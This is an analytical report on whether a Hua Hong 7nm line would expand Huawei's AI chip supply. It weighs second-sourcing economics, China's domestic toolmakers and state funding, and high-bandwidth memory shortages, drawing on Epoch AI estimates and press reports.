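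Both governments have therefore helped to turn Chinese buyers towards Huawei. In June, Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two companies were set to dominate the country's AI server market. Xu guessed in September that Ascend already outsold Nvidia in China, though he had no exact figures. However, analysts told the Associated Press that Chinese developers still often train their models on American chips (*Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, ABC News, 2026). Huawei is negotiating with Chinese developers to begin large-scale training on the Ascend 950DT in 2027.

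No reliable figure exists for how far demand exceeds supply. The TMTPost column puts 2026 demand for Chinese AI chips at 4.2 million and SMIC's limit at 2.6 million. On a line of 70,000 wafers a month, that limit works out to about three chips per wafer, whereas Wccftech calculates eight Ascend 910Cs per wafer even at a yield of 20%. The column's gap of 1.6 million chips could therefore be far too large, or it could reflect wafers used for phone chips.

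The shortage argument is more convincing for 2027 and 2028 than for 2026. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly in those years, and notes that SMIC's wafer supply could become the limit if Huawei put more logic beside each unit of memory. A foundry needs years to develop a process and equip a production line, so if Huawei expected a wafer shortage in 2028, it would have had to start working with Hua Hong at about the time it reportedly did.

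### What a second foundry would give Huawei

Even if SMIC could supply enough wafers, Huawei would have reasons to want another supplier, which economists call a second source. Two papers from the 1980s explain why a second source can matter so much, especially in semiconductors.

In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (1988), Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini begin with a customer that must spend money before it can use a product, as a chip designer must to adapt its circuits to a foundry. If the product is worth *v* to the customer, adapting costs *k* and the price is *p*, the customer comes out ahead only if *p* is below *v* − *k*. Once the customer has adapted, *k* is already spent and it will pay anything up to *v*, so a sole supplier can then raise the price. Customers who foresee the increase won't adapt in the first place, so the supplier can gain by licensing a competitor, whose presence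 holds later prices down.

Andrea Shepard's *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (1987) applies similar reasoning to quality. Customers care about things that are hard to write into an enforceable contract, such as prompt delivery. A sole supplier may neglect these things once its customers are committed. Licensing a rival gives it a reason to keep up its standards, which attracts more customers.

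In both models, the first supplier chooses to bring in a competitor. The classic example is Intel's licensing of its early processors to AMD, although Intel did so because IBM insisted on two sources before it would build its personal computer around an Intel chip. Huawei's case is further from the theory because Huawei, the buyer, is creating the second source itself. Customers already want more 7nm wafers than SMIC can make, so SMIC has no need to reassure them by licensing its process to Hua Hong.

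Unlike a licensed second source, Hua Hong doesn't automatically receive a working process, so Huawei has to supply engineers and accept the risk of failure. Nobody has reported a licence from SMIC. Other designers can then use the line that Huawei helped to build, and its competitor Biren is reportedly doing so for a tape-out. Huawei could protect itself by reserving wafers in advance, though no report mentions such an agreement.

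The textbook benefit of a second supplier is a lower price. SMIC has told customers to expect "fairer pricing", meaning higher prices, and its profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to James. The price rise has been reported, but it is a guess that Huawei pays it or went to Hua Hong because of it. Hua Hong could help Huawei to negotiate a lower price only once SMIC had capacity to spare, because during the shortage SMIC could sell other waiting chip designers any wafers that Huawei gave up.

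Priority for wafers probably matters more to Huawei than price, because a customer that can't get wafers loses far more in chip sales than it would by paying more for them. Epoch AI roughly assumes that one Ascend 950DT sells for about $20,000. At SMIC, Huawei competes for capacity with other designers that Beijing also wants to succeed. It could hope for better treatment at Hua Hong, where it helped develop the process and the 7nm line has few other customers. This motive is also an inference, but it fits the reported queue at SMIC and Huawei's admission that it can't meet demand.

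Huawei also lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020, with only four months' warning before the last shipments. A fire, contamination or a new US measure against SMIC could stop SMIC's advanced lines. If that happened, even a small working line at Hua Hong would save Huawei from having to start again with no manufacturer.

### What it would cost

Huawei would first have to redraw its circuits to follow Hua Hong's design rules. The circuits that exchange data with memory and other chips are harder to move than others because they depend on the exact electrical behaviour of the transistors. Engineers have to redesign and test them for each process.

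The new design then needs its own masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each printing step. SMIC's masks would be useless at Hua Hong unless the two processes were nearly identical. A foundry without EUV machines also needs extra masks for its repeated exposures.

The first wafers usually take around three months to produce, and Huawei then has to qualify the chips. Its engineers run samples at high temperature and raised voltage, typically for 1,000 hours, to see how they age. If too many samples fail, the engineers have to correct the design or the process and repeat the test. Large customers may then want to test the chips themselves, since a chip from Hua Hong could run at a different speed or use more power than the same model from SMIC.

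Money is probably not the main difficulty. If, for illustration, the whole transfer cost $100 million and Hua Hong then made 500,000 chips, the cost would be $200 a chip, about 1% of the assumed price of an Ascend 950DT.

Engineers and time are scarcer. Huawei has brought the first Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and plans the 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029. If its engineers needed a year to move the 950 to Hua Hong, the 960 would already be out before Hua Hong could make the 950. Huawei might do better to design a later chip for both SMIC and Hua Hong from the start, or to move an older chip that still sells. The 910C would be a candidate if Hua Hong's process resembled SMIC's N+2, but nobody has reported that Huawei intends to move it.

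Huawei could gain a weak second source in Hua Hong and, less visibly, slow SMIC's improvement. Foundries raise their yields by making large numbers of chips and tracing what went wrong with the bad ones, so each learns less when an order is split between two. The TMTPost column claims that Huawei's test chips supplied more than 60% of the data SMIC used to validate N+2. It gives no source for the figure, but if the figure is even roughly right, SMIC would notice the loss of Huawei's engineers.

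### The risks that both foundries share

The main objection to the dependence argument is that SMIC and Hua Hong face many of the same risks. Both companies rely on the same few makers of chipmaking machines, and the US restricts both companies. A second supplier protects Huawei only if a disruption leaves one of the two running.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each foundry has a 5% chance in a given year of a long stoppage from some cause of its own, and that there is a 10% chance of an event that stops both. Huawei would then have a 14.5% chance of losing its supply with one foundry and a 10.2% chance of losing all of it with two. The second foundry removes almost all the risk from separate stoppages but none of the risk from shared ones. Most of the risk therefore remains whenever the shared risk is the larger one, as it plausibly is for Chinese foundries under US controls.

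| Event | Protection that Hua Hong would give Huawei |
|---|---|
| Fire, contamination or breakdown at SMIC's 7nm fab | Good, up to the number of wafers Hua Hong can make |
| SMIC allocates more wafers to other designers | Good, if Huawei has reserved wafers at Hua Hong |
| New US restrictions on SMIC alone | Partial, until the US extends them to Hua Hong |
| A power failure or lockdown across Shanghai | Little, because both companies have advanced fabs there |
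| A ban on machines, spare parts or servicing for all of China | None |

US rules have often restricted some Chinese chipmakers more than others. Industry sources told CSIS that three other Chinese plants, one of them Huawei's own, had legally bought machines that SMIC needed. The rules restricted some of that equipment by user and purpose, and two of the buyers had promised to make only chips less advanced than 14nm. Hua Hong, whose published processes stop at 22nm, could have had similar access. If Huawei chose Hua Hong partly for that reason, the advantage was short-lived, because the US letters of April 2026 restricted tool shipments to two Hua Hong plants before the 7nm line was due to reach its initial capacity.

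The shared shortage of machines also weakens the first step of the argument. If Hua Hong and SMIC compete for the same limited supply, each machine that goes to Fab 6 is one that SMIC can't install, and China gains no 7nm capacity overall. Huawei might still benefit by getting a larger share of the same total.

Hua Hong could, however, assign some of Fab 6's existing machines to 7nm work without taking any from SMIC. A fab that makes 28nm chips already uses immersion lithography machines, and Patel and colleagues point out that one of ASML's older immersion models can print 7nm-class chips if the owner accepts slow production and low yields. Hua Hong would make fewer 28nm and 22nm chips for its present customers if it did this.

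## The case that Huawei and Beijing are building their own production chain

A line that starts at a few thousand wafers a month would add little to Huawei's chip supply, but it would be large enough to test Chinese machines and materials. If Huawei mainly wants that testing from Hua Hong, the project could be worthwhile even with poor yields. Fab 6 would then be one part of a larger domestic system of toolmakers, material suppliers and plants, with Huawei involved at most stages.

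Huawei has been open about part of this strategy since it lost access to TSMC. In September 2020 its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said of Chinese suppliers of chip manufacturing, equipment and materials, "Helping them is helping ourselves." The remark appears in *Huawei develops plan for chip plant to help beat U.S. sanctions*, a 2020 Financial Times story carried by the Los Angeles Times. Two people told the Financial Times that Huawei planned a Shanghai plant free of American technology, which would start at 45nm and reach 20nm by late 2022. The plant would be run by Shanghai IC R&D Center, a research company whose major shareholders included Hua Hong Group.

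Huawei was reportedly working with a Hua Hong affiliate more than four years before the 7nm research began. But it wanted that plant for telecoms equipment, and nobody has reported that the 7nm project grew out of that earlier work. Huawei and the research company declined to comment at the time.

Since then Huawei has moved into other parts of the chain. It has combined chip-design programs from several Chinese developers into one working set and tried it on a real chip, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). Nikkei, as relayed by TrendForce, reported that Huawei was also backing an effort to turn Zhuhai Cornerstone into a full-range supplier of chipmaking chemicals.

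### SiCarrier

The toolmaker SiCarrier is the only reported link between this wider effort and Fab 6. It started in Shenzhen in 2021, and the city government owns it, according to the business site Verdict. Reuters describes SiCarrier as Huawei-backed. Alfaro, in *China's Future in the Chip Industry*, calls its origins unclear but reports that it is probably a Huawei spin-off. Huawei has denied any affiliation, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which recounts a Financial Times investigation.

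The denial and the reports may both be accurate, because Huawei could send engineers to a company, test its machines and find it customers without owning any of it. Public ownership by Shenzhen, where Huawei is based, would make this easy.

Most Chinese toolmakers specialise in one or two types of machine. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's SiCarrier challenges U.S. and EU with full spectrum of chipmaking equipment* that SiCarrier's catalogue at the 2025 Semicon China trade show offered nearly every type that a fab uses to process wafers. GreyB, a patent-research firm, lists SiCarrier machines for etching, depositing thin films, and measuring and inspecting the results. A SiCarrier subsidiary, Qiyunfang, released two chip-design programs in October 2025. Verdict, citing Reuters, reports that SiCarrier was seeking $2.8 billion in its first fundraising round and hoped to overtake Naura and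 AMEC, two established Chinese toolmakers.

A catalogue doesn't show what fabs have bought. The evidence that SiCarrier knows something about 7nm production is slightly better. Xataka On's *Meet SiCarrier, the Little-Known Company Powering China’s Cutting-Edge Chip Production* reports that the method Huawei and SMIC used for their 7nm chips came from a SiCarrier patent for making 5nm chips with DUV machines. If so, SiCarrier could have helped Huali with the sequence of patterning steps as well as equipment. But a patent doesn't show who worked out the process in the fab, and SMIC has not confirmed the account.

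The account of SiCarrier's work for Huali comes from one "separate source" in Dawn's copy of the March Reuters story. The source said that SiCarrier had supported the research and that equipment was tested in Shenzhen, not at Fab 6, but did not say that Huali had since installed any of the machines. It is therefore unclear how many SiCarrier machines, if any, are in the 7nm line.

### Why a toolmaker needs a production line

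A toolmaker can test a new machine on blank wafers in its own laboratory, but it needs a fab to run real wafers to find out whether the machine is good enough. The fab typically splits a batch between the new machine and the one it already uses, finishes both halves in the same way and compares the chips. If the new machine's half is worse, engineers from both companies look for the cause, change the machine or its settings and run another batch. Some faults show up only in the finished chip, about three months after the wafer enters the fab, so a toolmaker may get only four full rounds of corrections a year from one line.

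Rare faults take even longer to find. A modern chip goes through hundreds of steps. If each of 500 steps ruined one wafer in 10,000, the fab would lose about 5% of its wafers, so each machine has to be at least that reliable. To be 95% confident that a machine meets that standard, the toolmaker would need to see it process about 30,000 wafers without a fault. A line running 3,000 wafers a month would take ten months to process that many, and two such lines would take five.

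JP Morgan analysts made the same point about lithography in July 2026. They wrote that a few working machines are not enough, because what matters is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". Overlay is how accurately the machine lines up each pattern with the ones beneath it. A 7nm process needs much more accurate overlay than a 28nm process because its repeated exposures have to fit together. Toolmakers therefore can't learn everything they need to know about 7nm from Hua Hong's existing lines.

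SMIC has such a line, but every wafer spoiled there is a lost sale because customers are waiting. Huali's new line has few customers, so it would lose fewer sales. Stanciuc argues that China had long lacked anyone with the money and leverage to make a fab commit to an unproven domestic machine. Huawei could do so by promising orders or by lending engineers to fix problems.

The drawback is that Huali is still developing its process, and when a test chip fails on a new process with new machines, engineers can't easily tell whether the process or the machines are at fault. A sensible fab would get the process working on familiar machines first, then replace them one at a time, but this would delay the benefit to toolmakers. Engineers cited in China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026) expect it to take years to bring domestic machines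 into active lines without a serious loss of yield.

### The plants said to serve Huawei

Journalists have also connected Huawei with plants other than Fab 6. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that one fab dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and that two more would follow in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) relays the newspaper's claim that the three together could eventually make more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. It was unclear who owned the three fabs.

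In July 2026, *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?*, a TechRadar article republished by ChinaTechNews, reported a larger claim, that Huawei runs a network of eleven fabs through state-owned companies. Some would make memory through a joint venture with SwaySure, a state-controlled company in Shenzhen. Huawei needs high-bandwidth memory for its Ascend chips, so it has a motive to make its own.

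| Claim | Reported by | Huawei's position |
|---|---|---|
| Three plants to supply Huawei's AI chips, 2025 to 2026 | Financial Times, citing unnamed sources | Denies planning a fab of its own |
| PengXinWei, a base for Huawei's chip research and pilot lines | Nikkei, citing unnamed sources | No response reported |
| Dongguan Guangmao, a Huawei-linked company aiming for chips beyond 10nm | Nikkei, citing unnamed sources | No response reported |
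| Eleven fabs, including memory plants with SwaySure | Blocks & Files, drawing on press reports and analysts' posts | Denies it |

The eleven-fab claim is the weakest of these because it only compiles earlier reports. TechRadar's best corroboration is that the US government has put many of the companies on its Entity List, which implies that American officials consider them part of one network. The officials may have good intelligence, but they don't have to publish it, and they have reason to list a company on suspicion. The Financial Times' 2025 satellite images are more direct evidence, showing an advanced production line that the newspaper attributed to Huawei and connected to SwaySure.

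Huawei's denials also rule out less than they seem to, because a company can truthfully say that it isn't building a fab if a city government owns the building and the machines. Stanciuc relays a Financial Times report from September 2026 that Huawei was testing a lithography machine "on its own production lines". That is hard to reconcile with Huawei having no plant at all, though these could be pilot lines for research.

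None of these plants was known to be making 7nm chips by March 2026, when Reuters still described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make them. The first of the three should have opened by then, so either it was late, it was making less advanced chips, or SMIC was running it. TechRadar notes that Huawei still relied on SMIC for its processors in July. The reports are therefore better evidence that Huawei wants its own production system than that it has one. Hua Hong, an experienced foundry, may have looked like a quicker route to 7nm than a new company.

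### The Chinese DUV immersion machine

Lithography is the weakest part of the domestic chain. Chinese makers of etching and deposition equipment have strong sales, but the planned output of domestic immersion lithography machines is five a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

The Information, a technology news site, reported on 27 July 2026 that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun making immersion machines and planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027. Two days later Reuters, citing one person, named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group in a story The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna has no website, but corporate records show that it was founded in August 2023 and that two state-owned shareholders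 back its registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion).

Huawei is connected through SiCarrier. Reuters' source said that Aishengna had absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier affiliate that had begun testing a prototype in 2025. Records show Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same Shanghai address. The shared address is among the firmest evidence in the account because it doesn't depend on an anonymous source.

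Sources disagree on who got the first machine. TransMedia's *Esta es la empresa china que ya tiene la codiciada máquina* (2026), from a Chilean website, names Huawei as the first customer, but no stronger source supports this. The Information's two sources expected deliveries during 2026 to SMIC, Hua Hong Semiconductor and the memory maker CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. In September the Financial Times reported that SMIC and Huawei were both testing a machine that Yuliangsheng had helped develop, probably the same machine or a closely related one. The evidence of early use is therefore strongest for SMIC, but it isn't known to have bought the machine.

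If SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT shared five machines equally, Hua Hong would get one or two. Even those might not go to Fab 6, because The Information's sources named Hua Hong's listed company. The sources may have meant the whole group, though.

The machine can't explain how Huali developed its 7nm process. That research reportedly began in 2025, before Aishengna delivered anything, and Reuters' source said the machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's. It also isn't wholly Chinese. The Financial Times reports that it uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The machine's maker can't order those lenses openly, so it will struggle to go from five machines to 20. It is more plausible that Huali will first get its 7nm line running on imported lithography machines and then become a place to test the Chinese one.

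### What the state has ordered and paid for

All these projects could also be the work of the government, with Huawei as its most capable contractor. Nikkei reported in February 2026 that China wanted to raise its output of 7nm and 5nm-class chips from fewer than 20,000 wafers (presumably per month) to 100,000 within one to two years. Some of its sources mentioned another 500,000 by 2030. That addition alone would be nearly 40% of what TSMC handles across all its processes, so it seems more an ambition than a plan. TrendForce's summary of the story notes doubts that China can get enough equipment even for the first target.

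The same report gives the only published explanation for Hua Hong's move into advanced chips. Central and local governments were pressing the main chipmakers to expand, and Hua Hong, which until then had made older kinds of chip, joined in. An initial 3,000 to 5,000 wafers a month at Huali would supply about 4 to 6% of the increase to 100,000. Most of the rest would have to come from SMIC's expansion and the Huawei-linked plants in southern China.

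State money is also easier to trace than Huawei's. According to TrendForce, Hua Hong Group and three investment funds, including the second phase of the national chip fund, sold their stakes in Huali Microelectronics. The listed company's subsidiary already held the rest, so Huawei had no direct stake. Huawei presumably had none in the company that probably controls Fab 6 either, since that company began with the same shareholders. Huawei could still have paid for engineers or machines, or paid in advance for wafers.

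Shanghai has a 100-billion-yuan fund for new industries, 45 billion of it for chips, and has set up three smaller funds to buy and merge companies in equipment, design software and materials. 张 (2026) describes these funds in *2026工博会“国芯展”首秀，上海集成电路产业规模保持强劲增长*, a report on an industry conference in the city on 12 October 2026. At the conference, Hua Hong Group signed cooperation agreements with four Chinese toolmakers: Naura, AMEC, ACM Research Shanghai and Hwatsing. Their main products etch, coat, clean and polish wafers.

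The agreements are consistent with a domestic production chain, but not with one that Huawei runs. Naura and AMEC signed agreements, but SiCarrier, which hopes to overtake them, did not. Hua Hong had dealt with AMEC for years. At AMEC's anniversary in August, Bai Peng, chairman of Hua Hong's listed company, promised more joint research and quicker large-scale use of Chinese machines, the news service 财联社 (2026) reported in *华虹宏力白鹏：将与中微长期深度协同*. AMEC is still far from being a general supplier. Its chairman hopes to cover over 60% of high-end equipment types within five years, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026).

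It is also unclear whether the agreements have anything to do with 7nm. 张 gives no sums and names no fab. Hua Hong's listed company is spending $4.17 billion to add 55,000 wafers a month of mature capacity in Wuxi, according to DIGITIMES, and would need plenty of equipment for that alone. The toolmaker AMEC had over 18 billion yuan of orders, with deliveries booked into the first half of 2027, as 张 reported two days later in *上海龙头企业闪耀国芯展，全产业链协同订单“爆棚”* (2026). Hua Hong may have signed an agreement partly to secure a place in the queue for equipment.

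In May 2026 Hua Hong Group and SMIC also set up a joint company in Shanghai to supply materials and reduce their reliance on the United States. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern, shows how much they have to do. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the type used in immersion machines, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Having the country's two largest foundries as customers would make it easier for a new supplier to invest. But the venture makes Hua Hong less useful to Huawei as a second source, because a bad batch from a shared supplier could stop production at both foundries.

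### Whether Huawei or Beijing is the driver

The strongest testimony that Huawei is the organiser comes from Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, who told the Financial Times that it was "playing a project management role in China's DUV push". Li (2026), in *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML*, also describes it as the central organiser that backs lithography suppliers and connects them with SMIC and other chipmakers. The work at Fab 6 gives this account some support, because a toolmaker owned by Shenzhen reportedly helped a foundry owned by Shanghai, even though Chinese cities tend to favour their own companies. Huawei has ties to both, which makes it an obvious go-between.

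But Huawei may be managing the project for the state, which owns SiCarrier, Aishengna, Hua Hong Group and probably most of the business that runs Fab 6. Li (2026) writes in *China's DUV shock* that Aishengna coordinates lithography production, and DIGITIMES reports that experts at the level of the State Council, China's cabinet, guided the testing of Aishengna's machines.

Chinese chipmakers can also build ties with domestic suppliers without Huawei's help. In Wuhan, 17 companies led by AMEC agreed in August 2026 to invest more than 6 billion yuan near the plant of YMTC, a maker of flash memory. TrendForce's *YMTC Deepens Supplier Ties as 17 IC Firms Commit RMB 6B* (2026) does not mention Huawei in its account of the deals. Nikkei describes JHICC, another memory maker, as a place where Chinese companies test new equipment on a working production line. Hua Hong's agreements with toolmakers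 look much like these cases.

The documents therefore suggest that the state is the owner and funder, while anonymous sources and analysts describe Huawei as the company that makes the parts of the production chain work together. These roles are compatible, and the most likely arrangement combines them. That leaves open who decides what Fab 6 makes and for whom, and Huawei's chip supply depends on that decision. A national facility would divide its wafers among several designers, while a line built around Huawei's needs would use most of them for Ascend or Kirin chips.

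Biren's reported tape-out is the best clue so far to whether the line is shared. Biren competes with Huawei in AI chips, and it is a Shanghai company, so the city government has its own reasons to find it a foundry. One would expect a shared line to have customers like Biren. However, only one source reported the tape-out, and a tape-out uses few wafers. Huawei might even welcome it, because another company's test chips would help Huali find faults in the process at no cost to Huawei.

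Orders for volume production would be more informative. If Huali gave Biren or other designers a large share of its wafers while Huawei was still short of chips, Huawei would clearly not be in control. Priority for Huawei would prove less, since Beijing might itself prefer to give it the wafers. Better evidence in that case would be a contract in which Huawei paid in advance to reserve capacity, or one that let it decide who else could use the process. A line full of SiCarrier equipment would also suggest that Huawei had shaped it, while one that relied on Naura and AMEC would look more like the rest of China's chip industry.

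## The case that extra 7nm capacity will change little because memory is scarce

Fab 6 can make compute dies, but an AI chip also needs memory beside them. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026. If that is right, Hua Hong could master 7nm and Huawei might still sell few extra AI chips.

### Why an AI chip needs fast memory

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same compute dies but different memory. For a model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each, the 950DT, which reads 4 terabytes a second, takes 25 milliseconds to read the parameters once, and the 950PR, which reads 1.6 terabytes a second, takes 63 milliseconds. At full speed, either chip could do the arithmetic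 for one token in about 0.2 milliseconds, so the compute dies are idle for nearly all of that time.

In practice a chip answers many users at once and can use each reading of the parameters for all of them. That narrows the gap between reading time and arithmetic time, though each user's conversation also takes up memory. When the model takes in a prompt, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about 200 milliseconds of arithmetic but only one reading of the parameters.

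Huawei designed the 950PR for this stage, called prefill, and for recommendation systems. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) told the company's annual conference that the 950DT is for generating answers and training models. The table also includes memory figures from Epoch AI and ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and the 2027 dates from AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

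| Chip | Speed in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format (quadrillion operations a second) | Memory | Memory speed | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | No native FP8 support | 128 GB of foreign HBM | 3.2 TB/s | 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 | 128 GB of HiBL 1.0 | 1.6 TB/s | Early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 | 96 or 144 GB of HiZQ 2.0 | 4 TB/s | Late 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | 2 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | Early 2027 |
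| Ascend 960PR | 2 | – | – | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | 4 | – | 14.4 TB/s | 2028 |

HiBL and HiZQ are Huawei's names for its own memory. Xu called both HBM, but Epoch AI thinks HiBL is probably closer to LPDDR, the ordinary memory in phones. HiBL is slow for HBM, and a purported photograph of the 950PR shows the memory too far from the compute dies to be HBM.

### How Epoch AI counts Huawei's chips

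Epoch AI based most of its 2026 estimate on memory supply. It estimated how many gigabytes of memory Huawei could get from each source, then divided by the number of gigabytes in the chip that can use that type of memory.

Chinese companies bought roughly 13 million 16 GB stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or 166 million GB. The Ascends made in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million GB, if a fifth of them failed in packaging. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs at the same failure rate. HBM smuggled in during 2025 would have left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

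The table below gives the estimates for all the supplies. The last column converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. An Ascend 950 counts as half an H100, and Epoch AI's total implies that a 910C counts as about 0.8 of one.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
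| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for the year are equivalent to 23 million H100s. By that measure, Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, that share reaches only 6%.

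The 910C accounts for nearly 40% of Huawei's total, and Epoch AI expects the foreign memory for that chip to run out in 2026. Huawei will then have to replace that output in 2027 before its total can grow.

The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI calls them highly speculative because it inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and assumed a price of $15 per GB. Chinese buyers pay several times the normal price on the grey market, according to people cited in Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). If the real price was $45, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory. Epoch AI took the 950PR figure from Huawei's reported plans instead of calculating it from the memory supply.

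### How far China's HBM makers have come

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of a computer. The manufacturer etches deep holes through the dies, fills them with copper, and grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre. It then stacks eight or twelve dies and joins them with tiny solder bumps. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer had a 97% chance of working, 78% of eight-layer stacks would work but only 69% of twelve-layer ones.

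CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had a 10% share of the world market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It is much further behind in HBM. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that accounted for most of the world's HBM revenue that quarter. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people who put the yield at 20 to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT needs two to four times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of good chips. One of the people said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

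That may be good enough for the 950DT, which Epoch AI thinks needs at least HBM3-class memory. But CXMT expected to start only limited production around the end of the year, too late to add much to Huawei's 2026 output. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing the AI chip.

For the longer term, Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM output in 2026 and 65% by 2028, as rivals such as Cambricon compete for more. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

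### What would happen to the extra dies

Each chip needs a pair of working dies and a set of suitable memory, so whichever is scarcer limits how many chips Huawei can finish. If Hua Hong supplied enough dies for another 200,000 Ascend 950s a year, Huawei would need a million more stacks of HBM to make them all into 950DTs, which have four stacks each, after allowing for packaging failures. That is nearly as much as Huawei's whole domestic supply for 2026, as estimated by Epoch AI. Without that memory, Huawei would put the extra dies into storage.

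Huawei has stockpiled dies from TSMC on a large scale before. The Decoder, summarising SemiAnalysis, reported that HBM was the real bottleneck at the time. But the size of the stockpile doesn't prove that memory was short, because Huawei had to buy the dies while it could.

Stored dies would protect Huawei against a stoppage at SMIC, but they lose value quickly. A 950 die stored for a year for lack of memory would have to compete with the 960DT, which is twice as fast.

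Even if memory is scarce overall, Huawei could still run short of dies for one chip, the 910C. The stockpiled foreign HBM is mostly an older type that fits the 910C but not the 950DT. Once the dies made by TSMC run out, Huawei can use the rest of this older memory only if a Chinese foundry makes more 910C dies.

### The chips that don't need HBM

If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR's memory, the HBM shortage doesn't affect half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Those 750,000 chips would need 96 million GB of memory, about as much as eight million phones with 12 GB each. CXMT makes far more ordinary memory than HBM, which takes up less than 9% of its DRAM wafer capacity in 2026. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum* that in September CXMT announced mass production on its fifth-generation DRAM platform and unveiled two LPDDR5X chips with more capacity than their predecessors.

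Ordinary memory is also expensive. China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026) reported that memory costs had risen five- to sevenfold since early 2025, as manufacturers moved production towards servers. Huawei has never said who makes HiBL. Epoch AI thinks it may be a custom product from one supplier, in which case its output may be harder to raise than that of phone memory.

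Card prices give some idea of what an extra pair of dies is worth to Huawei. Reuters reported in September that a 950PR sold for more than 80,000 yuan and that Huawei was quoting over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT. Both cards use the same compute dies, so most of the difference probably reflects the memory and what customers will pay for it. Huawei would earn far more by putting every pair of dies into a 950DT, and the obvious reason it doesn't is a lack of HBM.

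Once the HBM has run out, Huawei can still put more dies into the cheaper 950PR, so extra capacity at Hua Hong would let it make more of that chip. The gain would be smaller than the number of extra dies suggests, but at 80,000 yuan a card, even 100,000 more chips a year would bring in 8 billion yuan.

Customers may not want unlimited numbers of 950PRs. The chip handles prefill, the first stage of answering a question, well but is slow at the second stage, and Epoch AI's estimate already includes more than two 950PRs for every 950DT. Buyers could pair them with older Ascends or Nvidia chips, or use them for recommendations, but at some point more prefill capacity is useless without chips that are faster at the second stage. The price of the 950PR had risen by about 30% since the start of 2026, which suggests that Huawei had not reached that point, although more expensive memory would also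 have pushed the price up.

### Phones, servers and the November rule

Hua Hong could also free capacity at SMIC without adding any AI chips. If Huawei moved some Ascend dies to Fab 6, SMIC could use the freed wafers for Kirin phone processors, which don't use HBM and probably take more of SMIC's capacity than the Ascend 950. Huawei's AI systems also contain many other chips. According to AsiaOne, Huawei has developed 11 based on UnifiedBus, its technology for linking processors. It also sells Kunpeng server processors. Huawei could use more wafers for all of these. But this argument is about Huawei's business as a whole, and making it means accepting much of the sceptical case about AI.

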